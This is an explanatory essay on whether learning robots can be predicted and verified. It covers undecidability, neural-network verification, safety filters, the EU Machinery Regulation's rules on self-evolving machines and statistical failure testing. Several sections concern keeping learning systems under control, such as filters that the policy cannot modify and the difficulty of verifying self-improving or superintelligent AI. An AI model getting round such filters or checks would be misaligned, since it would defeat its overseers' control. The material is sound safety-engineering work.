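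Now suppose someone had a checker that could tell, for any robot program, whether the robot would ever move its gripper past the edge of the table. We could use it to solve the halting problem:

1. Take any program P and any input x.
2. Write a robot program R that holds the arm still while it runs P on x. If P finishes, R moves the gripper past the edge.
3. R crosses the edge exactly if P finishes on x.
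4. The checker's verdict on R therefore settles whether P finishes, which no program can do for every P.

The same construction works for any other non-trivial property. If a robot that never moves lacks the property, we replace the last movement in R with the behaviour of a program that has it. If the motionless robot has the property, we use a program that lacks it.

### Why a frozen policy escapes the theorem

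Rice's theorem rules out a single checker that works for every program, including programs that run forever. A frozen policy is one program, and it performs a fixed number of operations each time it computes a movement. If the robot stops after 10,000 commands, then P either finishes within that time or never makes the gripper move, so the proof no longer works. Given a finite model of the room and the shirt, a computer could in principle check every possible case. Engineers can also prove that a particular simple program works, such as the one that blocks commands beyond the edge of the table, even if they can't check every other program.

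Checking every possible input is hopeless in practice. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, with 256 levels for each colour, can take more than 10³⁶²⁰⁰⁰ different forms. Cleverer methods don't try each image separately, but the problem remains hard in the worst case, even for simple networks. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Deciding whether any permitted input can push such a network's output to a given limit is NP-complete. A proposed input is easy to check by running the network. But a method that always found the answer quickly would also solve a large class of other hard problems quickly, and nobody knows such a method.

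The reason is that ReLU units can encode logical puzzles. Let a, b and c be inputs between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. The condition "a or b or not c" becomes

1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c))

which is 1 if at least one part is true and 0 if none is. To rule out values between true and false, we add the term ReLU(a − ½) + ReLU(½ − a), which reaches ½ only if a is exactly 0 or 1, and do the same for b and c. If we add up these terms for a long list of conditions, the output reaches its highest conceivable value only if some assignment of true and false satisfies the whole list. Deciding whether such an assignment exists is a classic NP-complete problem.

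Each unit is either on or off, which helps a checker because the network is a simple linear formula once we know which units are on. But 300 units allow up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. To check a whole fold, we would also have to follow the network through about 2,000 decisions. Complete checking is still possible. NP-completeness means it can take a lot of computation, but many networks are far easier to check than the worst case.

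Rice's theorem applies again if a robot can rewrite its own program without limit and has unlimited time and memory. Such a robot can turn into any program, including R, so no general checker can decide whether it will ever cross the edge. A real robot's memory is finite, but it has far too many possible states to check one by one.

Most continual learning is less open-ended, since it only changes the numbers in a network of fixed size. Engineers can treat each update as a new frozen policy and check it before use. They can also put the program that blocks dangerous commands where the robot can't modify it. That program would then stop R at the edge of the table whether or not P ever finished.

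### Who checks the checker?

In *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, Yampolskiy (2016) raises a different objection to proof. Our trust in a proof depends on whoever or whatever checked it. A faulty checker might accept a faulty proof, so the checker needs checking too, and so does whatever checks it. The chain usually ends with a person, whose reasoning nobody can verify. Yampolskiy concludes that we can never be completely certain about a proof or a piece of software, especially AI, which behaves in new ways in new situations. Self-improving software is even harder to verify, and ideally each generation would produce a proof of its own safety for outsiders to examine.

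Like the argument from induction, the regress rules out only certainty, and it applies to bridges as much as to robots. Yampolskiy accepts that more checking can give us as much assurance as we are willing to work for. If each of two checkers misses 1% of faulty proofs, and their mistakes are independent, only one in 10,000 will get past both. But their mistakes may not be independent, because both checkers may share a mistaken assumption about the robot's brakes.

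### Predicting something more intelligent

Yampolskiy also argues that a person can't predict the actions of something smarter than any person. If you could accurately predict every decision of a superintelligence, you could make the same decisions yourself. You would then be as smart as it is, which contradicts the definition of a superintelligence as smarter than any person.

A chess program's exact moves are hard to predict, but its results, its success rate and the limits on what it may do are fairly predictable. Yampolskiy points out that the developers of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, did not know which move it would make at each turn and could predict only that it would try to win. Still, anyone can predict that a strong program will beat an ordinary player. Under the chess rating system, a player rated 800 points above an opponent can expect to score about 99% of the available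 points. We can also be sure that the program won't move a rook diagonally, because the rules don't allow it.

Developers can predict even a chess program's exact moves if the program involves no chance and they have a second copy and an equally fast computer. They don't have to get any better at chess themselves. The proof therefore applies only to people who work without such help. Anyone with a copy of a robot's frozen policy can also predict what it will do by running the copy, as long as they know which images the robot will see. This works even if the policy is so complex that one has to run it to find out what it does, which is Stephen Wolfram's view of some programs, cited by Yampolskiy.

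Yampolskiy's *Unpredictability of AI* rejects only precise and consistent prediction of specific actions, and it quotes several people who are more optimistic about other kinds of prediction. Nick Bostrom, for example, expects an AI's values to reveal much about its long-term effects, and Michael Nielsen notes that the laws of physics exclude some possibilities. Other writers use "Vingean uncertainty" to mean being less sure of a very intelligent agent's actions but more sure of their outcome. Ronald and Sipper similarly expect autonomous robots to surprise us mildly, whereas industrial robots should not surprise us at all.

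The comparison with chess is too reassuring in one respect, because in chess only winning matters and the rules define it. A robot that we ask to tidy a room might succeed but throw away a letter on the way. Yampolskiy notes that there are many ways to reach a goal, that most have bad side effects, and that we may not even know exactly what goal the system has. Predicting that a robot will succeed doesn't tell us whether we will like how it does so. This is a problem even with a robot that is worse than people at most things, since it can still find a method that nobody thought of.

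The table shows what each argument rules out for the four targets of prediction.

| Argument | Assumptions | Exact movements | Outcome of one attempt | Failure rate | Leaving permitted states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chaos | Positive λ, an imperfectly known starting state, and no feedback that removes the errors | Ruled out beyond the horizon | Ruled out only where tiny differences decide the result | Not ruled out | Not ruled out if something enforces the limits |
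| Rice's theorem | One checker for all programs, with unlimited time and memory | Not ruled out for a limited time | Not ruled out if the attempt has a time limit | Not ruled out for attempts with a time limit | Ruled out for all programs at once, but not for a frozen policy over a limited time |
| NP-completeness | A complete check of any ReLU network, however awkward | Not ruled out | Not ruled out | Not ruled out | Possible, but sometimes too expensive |
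| Regress of checkers | Prediction requires complete certainty | Only certainty ruled out | Only certainty ruled out | Only certainty ruled out | Only certainty ruled out |
| Greater intelligence | A system smarter than any person, and a forecaster without a copy of it | Ruled out as a complete and precise forecast | Not ruled out if its goal and ability are known | Not ruled out | Not ruled out if the limits hold whatever it decides |

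## The case that a learning robot can be kept within proven bounds

Engineers can enforce limits on a robot despite chaos and undecidability. Many therefore aim to prove, by formally verifying a model, that the robot will never do certain things, rather than predict everything it will do. If the robot keeps learning, they also need some assurance that the proof still applies as its policy changes.

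### Checking again after each change

*Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (Gordon, 2000) proposes agents that learn while in use and recheck their rules after every change. The title refers to science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's First Law, which forbids a robot to harm a person or allow a person to come to harm. No computer can check a law that general, so Gordon replaces it with specific rules such as "Never delete a user's file".

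Each agent follows a plan with a finite number of states and a list of permitted transitions between them. In Gordon's example, a lander on another planet works with two rovers. A collecting rover picks up samples and hands them to a delivery rover, which takes them to the lander. The lander can receive samples, transmit data to Earth or pause. The delivery rover must never deliver while the lander is transmitting, and whenever the collecting rover hands over samples, the lander must eventually switch to receiving.

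Before the mission, a program called a model checker combines the three plans and searches every state the vehicles can reach together. During the mission, the vehicles change their plans one step at a time to cope with unexpected events, and the model checker runs again after each change. If a change breaks a rule, the vehicle must try another. The check can be slow because the number of combined states grows exponentially with the number of agents, so Gordon looked for changes that need no new check.

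Deleting a transition is such a change. Suppose the lander's transmitter breaks and the lander removes transmitting from its plan. A plan is a set of permitted action sequences, and a deletion only removes sequences from this set. Any rule that every sequence obeyed before the deletion is therefore still obeyed by every sequence that remains. However, a deletion can leave a plan with no sequences. Such a plan obeys every rule but is useless, so the learner has to check for this separately.

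Adding a transition is not safe, because it can allow sequences that the original proof did not cover. If the vehicles can reach a new transition that lets the rover deliver while the lander is transmitting, the plan violates a rule it previously satisfied.

Some changes are safe for only one kind of rule. For example, an agent might learn to stay in its current state where it used to move on. Within a single plan, this can't break a rule that something must never happen, because it makes no new action possible. But it can break a rule that something must eventually happen, because the agent may now wait forever. For changes that aren't guaranteed to be safe, Gordon developed algorithms that re-check only the affected part of the plan. One of them was up to half a billion times faster than re-checking the whole plan.

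This is harder to apply to current robots. Gordon cites a model checker that handled a system with 10¹²⁰ states, but a single small camera image can take far more forms than that. Retraining a neural network also changes billions of numbers at once, and nobody can tell whether an update only removes behaviour or also adds some. The result about deletions is still useful for the limits around a policy. If a proof covers every command that a speed limit allows, engineers can lower the limit without repeating the proof, but they need a new proof to raise it.

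### Proving that a neural network brakes in time

For neural networks, engineers use reachability analysis, which follows a whole set of states at once. Take a robot that rolls along a straight track towards a glass door and must never come closer to it than 0.5 metres. Once a second, a tiny network reads the distance *d* in metres and sets the speed *v* for the next second:

v = 0.5 × ReLU(d − 1) − 0.5 × ReLU(d − 3)

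The robot drives at 1 metre per second when it is far away, starts to slow down at 3 metres, and would stand still at 1 metre. To keep the example simple, assume that it can change its speed instantly. The analysis then has four steps:

1. Choose the set of start states. Here the robot may start anywhere from 2 to 3 metres away.
2. Bound the network's output. The first ReLU unit gives a number from 1 to 2 and the other gives 0, so the speed is between 0.5 and 1 metre per second.
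3. Compute the set of next states. The smallest conceivable distance is 2 − 1 = 1 metre, and the largest is 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 metres.
4. Check this set against the forbidden region. Every distance from 1 to 2.5 metres is allowed, so the first second is safe, and this set becomes the start set for the next round.

In the second round, the speed is between 0 and 0.75 metres per second, so the distance afterwards is between 0.25 and 2.5 metres. This range overlaps the forbidden region, but it is a false alarm, because the calculation combined a distance of 1 metre with a speed of 0.75 metres per second, which the network outputs only at 2.5 metres. Crude bounds like these never miss a collision that is possible in the model, but they produce more and more false alarms as the errors add up.

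Better methods keep track of how the speed depends on the distance. Between 1 and 3 metres, the speed at distance d is 0.5(d − 1), so the distance one second later is 0.5d + 0.5. The start set of 2 to 3 metres then shrinks to between 1.5 and 2 metres, and after another second to between 1.25 and 1.5. From any distance between 1 and 3 metres, the robot is between 1 and 2 metres away a second later, which is still within the original range. The robot therefore never gets closer than 1 metre.

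The model can also include some uncertainty about the world. If wheel slip makes the robot travel up to 10% more or less than the network commands, the set after one second widens to between 1.45 and 2.1 metres, but the robot still never gets closer than 1 metre.

In a larger network, no single formula describes the output over the whole start set, so verification tools enclose the output between simpler linear bounds. If the bounds are too loose, the tools split the problem into cases and deal with each one separately. For example, a certain ReLU unit may be on in one case and off in the other.

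### What current tools can handle

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the main contest for such tools. A tool gets 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one. Each benchmark is a set of related problems with a total time limit of six hours, enough for, say, 100 problems of 3.6 minutes each. Eleven teams entered, up from eight a year earlier (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with splitting into cases.

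One verification benchmark uses a fairly large network, VGG16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. But a typical problem is to determine whether the network still classifies a single image correctly after any small change to that image. The laundry policy of Amin and colleagues is about 35 times as large as VGG16, and a proof about its behaviour would have to cover every image it might receive. Ladner and colleagues still describe the verification of neural networks as an open problem.

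It is harder to verify a network together with the machine it controls, as in the braking example. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which four tools worked on 12 benchmarks of this kind. Five tools took part on 12 benchmarks in 2025, according to EasyChair's *ARCH25*, so the field is small and doesn't seem to be growing. The controllers in such benchmarks have typically had at most a few hundred units, and they take in about a dozen numbers, such as positions and speeds, rather than camera images. According to JuliaReach's *ARCH2025 AINNCS RE*, the team's full set of 2025 benchmarks should take at most two hours to run. Engineers could therefore re-check a small controller every night after it has learned, but not between two commands.

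For a robot that folds laundry, the model is an even bigger obstacle than the network. In the braking example, the next state is the distance minus the speed. For laundry, engineers would need a formula for what the cameras will show after the gripper pulls on a crumpled shirt, and nobody has one. A proof about the whole folding policy is therefore unlikely for now, so engineers prove things about a simpler program around it.

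### Safety filters

The program that blocks commands beyond the edge of the table is a simple safety filter. More elaborate filters also account for the robot's braking distance. Suppose the robot on the track has a new, unverified policy. Its brakes can slow it by 2 metres per second every second, so at 1 metre per second it needs 1²/(2 × 2) = 0.25 metres to stop. Ten times a second, a filter checks whether the robot could still stop before the forbidden region after carrying out the next command.

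If a faulty policy always commands 1 metre per second, the filter lets the robot continue until it no longer has enough room to stop after another command. At 0.5 metres from the forbidden region, the next command would leave 0.4 metres, which is enough, so the filter allows it. At 0.4 metres, it would leave 0.3, which is also enough. At 0.3 metres, it would leave only 0.2, which is too little, so the filter brakes and the robot stops 5 centimetres short of the region.

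A proof by induction shows that this always works. The robot starts in a state from which it can stop in time. The filter lets a command through only if the robot can still stop in time afterwards. Otherwise the robot brakes, which is sufficient because it could stop in time before the command. So the robot can stop in time after every step. The proof doesn't depend on the policy, so the policy can keep learning as long as it can't change the filter.

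But a filter can use only what the robot can measure. Joint sensors are enough to keep a gripper above a table, but to keep it away from a child's hand, the robot has to recognise the hand, probably with another neural network. Leahy and colleagues point out that following a rule about stopping for pedestrians involves perceiving a person, deciding what to do and carrying out the decision. Engineers may be able to verify each step, but combining the results into a single claim about the robot is difficult.

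A filter also needs a safe action to take when it overrides the policy. A slow robot on wheels can stop, but a walking robot that freezes in mid-stride may fall on someone. A robot can also get stuck if its policy keeps proposing a movement that the filter blocks. Gordon similarly points out that checks of this kind prevent a forbidden action but don't ensure that the plan is still a good one without it.

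### Open-ended instructions

All these methods need someone to write the rules and the model, which is impractical for a household robot that receives a new request every few minutes. Quartey (2026), in *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, a dissertation at Brown University, tries to generate much of this material automatically. It describes three systems:

- LIMP translates an instruction into explicit constraints and a map of the relevant objects, so that people can inspect how the robot has understood the request.
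- REALM maintains a three-dimensional model of the scene, predicts how a planned action will change it, and updates it for the next instruction.
- PACTS learns skills that output both movements and predictions of their effects, such as whether the robot is now holding an object, so that it can notice a failure and make a new plan.

One of Quartey's examples is a request to bring a red book from a table to a sofa. The owner might also want the robot to stay out of part of the room on the way. A description of the final state can't express that restriction, but temporal logic can, because it has symbols for "eventually" and "always". Gordon's rovers had to obey rules of these same two kinds.

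The dissertation makes proofs somewhat more practical outside the laboratory, but its methods take much of their input from learned models, which can be wrong. If the robot mistakes a red box for the book, it may carry out a correct plan with the wrong object. PACTS might also predict that the robot is holding the book when it has just dropped it. Quartey acknowledges this limit and claims only that people can assess such robots "under the assumptions of their models".

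### A proof covers only a model

Critics can object that the proofs apply to a model of the robot, which may not match the real robot its owner uses. For example, if a wet floor halves the robot's braking power, the robot needs 0.5 metres to stop. A filter still set for 0.25 metres brakes too late, and the robot ends up 20 centimetres inside the forbidden region even though the proof is correct. Rounding can also cause a mismatch, because many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Ladner and colleagues had to allow for differences of up to 0.0001 when they judged whether a tool had found a real violation.

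A separate monitor can detect some of these mismatches. Leahy and colleagues give the example of a vehicle whose brakes no longer slow it as quickly as they should. The monitor can detect the change, but it can't determine whether the vehicle should brake earlier, stop altogether or avoid dangerous conditions. Engineers also need a way to tell whether a robot has left the conditions they designed it for or whether they described those conditions badly. Carmakers specify these conditions in terms of roads, weather and time of day, but there is no established equivalent for homes, which vary in other ways.

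An even more basic problem is that nobody has an agreed formula for "do not damage the laundry". Engineers could limit the robot's pull on a garment to 10 newtons, roughly the weight of a litre of water. But a delicate blouse might tear under less force, and untangling a pair of jeans might take more. No limit on force would stop the robot from folding a leaking pen into a white shirt. Leahy and colleagues consider this a general difficulty. We expect people to act reasonably, but what is obviously reasonable to a person is very hard to write down as requirements.

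Engineers can reply that partial rules are still worth proving. In conventional engineering, they start from an overall safety target and work out how reliable the sensors, motors and control system each must be. Proofs about models have also prevented real harm. Gordon cites a system for making buildings more resistant to earthquakes, in which a model checker found an error that would have made the vibrations worse.

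A proof also makes its assumptions explicit, so engineers can test them one at a time. The robot on the track could test its brakes every morning. If they had lost half their power, it could lower its top speed to 0.7 metres per second, which would keep its stopping distance just under 0.25 metres. Testing brakes is far easier than finding out what a network with billions of parameters has learned.

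This reply is convincing for harms that engineers can describe using position, speed and force, such as a heavy arm hitting someone's head. It is much weaker for harms that depend on what an object is or how much its owner values it, where engineers have to rely mostly on failure rates from tests.

Robots that keep learning make the problem harder, because an update can invalidate an assumption as well as a proof. Leahy and colleagues suggest that a robot might eventually update its own verification, such as by running new simulations after it learns something, but they note that this adds another checking system that must itself be verified.

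### European rules for machines that keep learning

Legislators have also limited learning machines without requiring a full prediction of their behaviour. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. It has special rules for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that work with some autonomy. Their control systems must not make them act beyond their "defined task and movement space", and it must be possible to correct them at all times. A machine must not change its own settings or rules, even while learning, if this could create a hazard. Where software performs a safety function, the machine must also be able to record data on its safety decisions, and the manufacturer must ensure that these data remain available for a year.

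Before selling a machine, a manufacturer must still predict some of its behavior, because the risk assessment has to cover foreseeable hazards from the way the machine is meant to evolve. The manufacturer of a laundry robot that keeps learning would have to consider that the robot may learn to move faster, but would not have to predict every new way it might fold a shirt.

The regulation is strictest when the safety system itself learns, because an outside body, not just the manufacturer, must then assess it. In the recitals, the European Union justifies this by the system's opacity, autonomy, connectivity and dependence on data, which may make harm more likely and more severe. The recitals exempt software that can't learn or evolve and only carries out programmed functions. A conventional safety filter would therefore be exempt from this requirement even if the policy behind it learned every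 day. This gives manufacturers a reason to choose this design, which is also the easiest to verify.

However, the regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term covers a network that was trained in the factory to recognise people and no longer changes. The regulation also excludes some household appliances that come under other European product laws, so it may apply to a laundry robot in a hotel but not to a similar one in a home.

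An amendment to European AI law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), has since removed machinery from the products to which the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems apply directly. It is part of the Digital Omnibus package and has been in force since 27 July 2026. The European Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these have to apply by 2 August 2028. The amendment doesn't change the rules on self-evolving behaviour or the starting date in January 2027.

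Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* criticises the change for leaving workers' protection uncertain for two years. It gives the hypothetical example of a forklift that doesn't brake because its AI fails to recognise a person, where no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. Manufacturers can follow the AI Act's technical standards in the meantime, but the article argues that standards can't replace legal duties.

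The criticism is only partly justified. The article finds no equivalent AI-specific obligations in the Machinery Regulation, but the regulation's rules on self-evolving behaviour do concern AI and include a duty to keep records. The regulation does lack comparable rules on the quality of training data. The same amendment also postponed the AI Act's requirements for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028, so they would not have applied to machinery before then anyway. The bigger danger is that the Commission misses its deadline, because the AI Act's requirements will no longer take effect automatically for machinery in August 2028.

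## Measuring how unpredictable a robot is by testing it

Where proofs are of little help, as with folding a torn blouse, engineers can have the robot fold many garments and count the failures. The count's usefulness depends mainly on how many attempts the robot makes and how closely they resemble its later work.

### The rule of three

Suppose a robot folds n shirts without a single failure. Its true failure rate p is probably not zero, but it can't be very high either. If each attempt fails with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find an upper limit for p, we look for the failure rate at which such a clean record would be a one-in-twenty stroke of luck:

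(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is called the rule of three. After n attempts without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

For a failure rate below 1%, this gives the same 300 clean attempts as the PAC formula did for a frozen policy. Showing that a robot fails less than once in 10,000 attempts takes 30,000 clean attempts, or 69 days of folding without a break. Showing that it fails less than once in a million would take a single robot 19 years. If the robot fails once during the test, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, so the 1% target takes 474 attempts instead of 300.

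The 95% also leaves room for error. About one in twenty robots that fail exactly 1% of the time would get through 300 attempts without a failure. If a company tests twenty such versions, the probability that at least one has no failures is about 63%, and publishing only that result will mislead customers. Testers can prevent this by setting the number of attempts beforehand and reporting every run.

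### Dyna's 24-hour run

In 2025, the American start-up Dyna Robotics had its model DYNA-1 fold napkins for 24 hours. *Where Autonomy Works*, a survey by Rivière and Denain (2026) for the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that it folded more than 850 napkins with a 99.4% success rate and no human intervention. Rivière and Denain consider Dyna's evidence of sustained operation the strongest of any laundry-folding company.

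A success rate of 99.4% on 850 napkins means about five failures. To work out a 95% interval, we look for the failure rates at which five failures would be surprisingly few or surprisingly many. A robot that averaged 11.67 failures per 850 napkins would have five or fewer only 2.5% of the time, and one that averaged 1.62 would have five or more only 2.5% of the time. Dividing both averages by 850 gives a failure rate between 0.19% and 1.37%, or a success rate between 98.6% and 99.8%. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports more than 700 napkins instead, but four failures in 700 would give a similar interval for the failure rate, 0.16% to 1.46%.

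By the same reasoning as the rule of three, 24 hours without an intervention show only that the robot needs help less than 3/24 times per hour, or once every eight hours on average. A laundry owner who wants to leave the robot alone all week would need a much longer test.

These intervals also cover only chance. Dyna tested its own robot on one kind of item, and the attempts may not have been independent, since a camera that slips out of place can spoil a hundred napkins in a row. The company's later work for Monster Laundry is more informative. According to Rivière and Denain, the robot folded over 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% passed the quality check. The error due to chance is only about 0.04 percentage points. However, passing the check doesn't show that the robot succeeded without help, because a towel that an employee straightened out might also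 pass.

### Small failure rates in long tasks

A failure rate of 1% is low for folding a napkin but high for a single step in a long task. If a robot has to complete 50 steps to cook a meal, and each succeeds 99% of the time, the chance that all 50 succeed is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. For the whole meal to succeed 99% of the time, each step could fail only about once in 5,000 attempts. By the rule of three, showing this would take about 15,000 attempts at each step without a failure.

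This calculation assumes that the steps fail independently. If the failures all occurred in the same few attempts, for example because the kitchen was too dark, up to 99% of the meals could succeed. If no two failures occurred in the same attempt, only half would. Testers therefore have to run the whole of a long task to measure its reliability, because they can't work it out from separate tests of the steps.

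The calculation also assumes that a robot can't repair a failed step. Suppose it notices nine out of ten failures and retries each of those steps once, again succeeding 99% of the time. Each step then fails only about 0.11% of the time, and the success rate for all 50 steps rises from 60% to 95%. Noticing a failure such as a dropped spoon may therefore help more than a slightly better grip, though a second try can't fix some failures, such as a broken egg.

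### Comparing two policies fairly

A success rate means little without the number of attempts. If a robot succeeds in 19 of 20 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is 75% to 99.9%. With 1,900 successes in 2,000 attempts, the rate is the same but the interval is 94% to 96%.

In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, the Toyota Research Institute's LBM team (2025) trained a model on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations of many different tasks, then fine-tuned it for one task at a time. The team ran 1,800 attempts on real robots and more than 47,000 in simulation to compare the fine-tuned models with policies that had learned only the task in question.

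The testers did not know which policy they were running. For each starting arrangement of objects, they ran every policy in random order before moving on to the next. They reproduced each arrangement by lining up the objects with a picture laid over the camera's view. Each policy had 50 attempts per task and condition on real robots, and normally 200 in simulation.

Averaged over all tasks, the fine-tuned models did better than the single-task policies. Of 16 simulated tasks from the training data, they were clearly better on three under normal conditions and on ten when the team changed things like the lighting, textures and camera position. They also needed less new data. At setting a breakfast table, a fine-tuned model trained on 15% of the demonstrations did better than a single-task policy trained on all of them.

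Even this study could miss moderate differences. With 25 successes in 50 attempts, the interval for the success rate is 36% to 64%. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 50% and 60% requires nearly 400 attempts with each policy. The Toyota team warns that many robotics papers may be measuring statistical noise because they use too few attempts.

Scoring errors also limit how precisely testing can measure failure rates. When other people checked about 27% of Toyota's real attempts, they disagreed with the original success score in 2.3% of cases. Toyota's tasks, such as slicing an apple, were harder to judge than the napkin task, but that much disagreement would hide a failure rate of 0.6%. Measuring very rare failures therefore requires more accurate scoring as well as more attempts.

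### Adding earlier knowledge

Engineers usually know something about a robot before they test it. Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots*, developed a method that combines such knowledge with what happens while the robot works. For failures that occur fairly often, the estimated rate is

(t₀ × λ₀ + n) / (t₀ + t)

Here λ₀ is the failure rate engineers expected, t₀ is how many hours of observation they think this expectation is worth, and n is the number of failures they observe in t hours of testing. Suppose they expected 0.1 failures per hour and trust this figure as much as they would trust 100 hours of observation. If the robot fails 11 times in 50 hours, the estimate is (10 + 11)/150 = 0.14 failures per hour, whereas the new observations alone would give 0.22.

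Experts may disagree about the starting values, so the method accepts ranges. If the initial expectation is given the same weight as 20 to 100 hours of testing, the estimate is between 0.14 and 0.19.

Catastrophic failures need different treatment, because engineers hope never to observe any. For these, the method requires only a partial belief, such as being 90% sure that a robot injures someone less than once in 100,000 hours. It calculates the lowest and highest estimates that any complete set of beliefs consistent with this statement could produce. After 1,000 hours without an injury, the highest estimate in this example is about one injury in 20,000 hours. If the engineers were only 50% sure, it would be about one in 3,500 hours. Because different starting beliefs change the estimate almost sixfold for the same clean record, anyone who publishes such an estimate should publish those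 beliefs too.

Zhao and colleagues demonstrated the method with a simulated underwater robot that inspects the anchor chains of floating wind turbines and cleans them with a water jet. Before each cleaning attempt, the robot looked for the plan that would clean the most chains while keeping the probability of a catastrophic failure at or below 5% and leaving enough energy to finish. At the third of six chains, all eight possible plans were acceptable at first. Seven were left after one failed attempt, and five after a second. The robot chose one of these, tried again and succeeded.

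This shows how a robot could use evidence during a mission instead of relying on an assessment made beforehand. But one simulated mission can't show whether the calculated ranges would match a real robot's failure rate.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction applies to single attempts. It puts a range around a forecast made by any method and guarantees how often such ranges will contain the actual result.

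Suppose a laundry robot estimates before each fold how long it will take. In nine earlier folds, its estimates were off by 3, 5, 6, 8, 11, 12, 15, 19 and 26 seconds. It now estimates 200 seconds for the next shirt. If the next error is equally likely to have any rank among the ten errors, it has an 80% chance of being one of the eight smallest. In that case, it is no larger than the eighth-smallest earlier error, which is 19 seconds. The fold therefore has an 80% chance of taking between 181 and 219 seconds.

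In general, for a guarantee of 1 − α with n earlier errors, we use the error with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. A 95% guarantee requires at least 19 earlier errors, and a 99.99% guarantee requires at least 9,999. Conformal prediction therefore still requires a lot of data to provide evidence about very rare failures.

The method needs no theory of cloth, and it works even if the estimates are poor, though the ranges are then wide. Its main assumption is that the data are exchangeable, meaning every order of the ten errors is equally likely. This is slightly weaker than independence, but it fails if the next shirt comes from a different home with heavier fabrics or the gripper has worn down since the earlier folds. Here too, engineers should count whole folds, not single images.

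The guarantee is also an average over all garments. If 80% of the laundry is T-shirts and the rest is dresses, the ranges could be right for 95% of the T-shirts and only 20% of the dresses, and still be right for 80% of the laundry overall. An owner who cares about the dresses should calibrate the method on them separately.

### Small changes that cause failures

The methods so far describe how a robot behaves under the test conditions. Researchers change those conditions to find out how quickly the results stop applying. Many use LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves household objects, because the best models succeed in well over 90% of attempts under its standard conditions.

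*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models while changing one of seven factors, such as the camera's viewpoint or the wording of the instruction. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports results for a newer model on the same benchmark. The table gives success rates in percent for the newer model and two of the older ones.

| Condition | π0 (2025 test) | OpenVLA-OFT (2025 test) | *ΔWAM* (2026) |
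|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 94.2 | 97.1 | 98.2 |
| Camera moved | 15.8 | 59.7 | 60.9 |
| Arm starts in a different position | 6.6 | 37.2 | 96.2 |
| Instruction reworded | 61.0 | 81.5 | 91.2 |
| Lighting changed | 79.6 | 85.8 | 86.8 |
| Objects added or moved | 70.4 | 77.1 | 58.4 |

On the unchanged tasks, the three models score within four points of each other, so the standard score is almost useless for predicting how they will cope with a different starting position. The newer model has nearly solved the problem of different starting positions, but it does worse than the other two when the objects change.

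Rewording the instruction had a fairly small effect on most of the older models, partly because a model that ignores its instructions isn't affected by their wording. When Fei and colleagues left the instruction blank, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on one of the four groups of tasks. When they asked for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the robot tended to carry out the original task. Testers should therefore include changes that ought to alter the robot's behaviour, as well as changes that ought not to.

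How far success falls depends heavily on the size of the change. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) reports that success fell from over 90% to 0.0% when the objects, starting positions, instructions and surroundings changed. Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-RIG*, found a more gradual decline when they altered only the robot's equipment, for example by moving the camera, wearing down the gripper pads or making the arm respond too strongly. Over five levels of severity, average success fell from 93.2% to 91.4%, 84.5%, 76.7%, 59.1% and 50.9%. A robot can thus tolerate a slightly bumped camera, but engineers need to know how far the camera can move before someone has to adjust it.

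A robot's resistance to one kind of change doesn't reliably predict its resistance to others. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a policy whose success rate dropped by only about one percentage point when the background changed but fell to 9.8% when the camera moved. Cui and colleagues found that extra training on altered images helped with camera changes but not with faults that don't show up in the images, such as a miscalibrated arm. In *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), one model succeeded about 61% of the time at all three levels of paraphrasing, but its success rate fell from 61% to 42.5% as typing errors became more severe.

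In a real home, several things change at once. In *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*, Sawada and Kasahara (2026) applied six changes to 400 simulated starting situations, first separately and then together. Some attempts succeeded under each change alone but failed under all six, while others failed under at least one change alone but succeeded under all six. These two groups made up as much as 34.5% of the attempts for one policy at one severity level. They can also cancel out, so the overall success rate can match what the separate tests would suggest even though 29% of the individual outcomes differ.

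Even a single mild change can have this effect. *RoboCasa-Shift* (2026) compared 80 pairs of simulated household attempts that differed only in the lighting. When the light changed slightly, the number of successes went from 59 to 58, but seven attempts that had succeeded now failed and six that had failed now succeeded. Some policies involve chance, so the attempts would have to be repeated in the original light to find out how many of the 13 switches were due to the lighting. Whatever the cause, the failure rate was far easier to predict than the outcome of one attempt.

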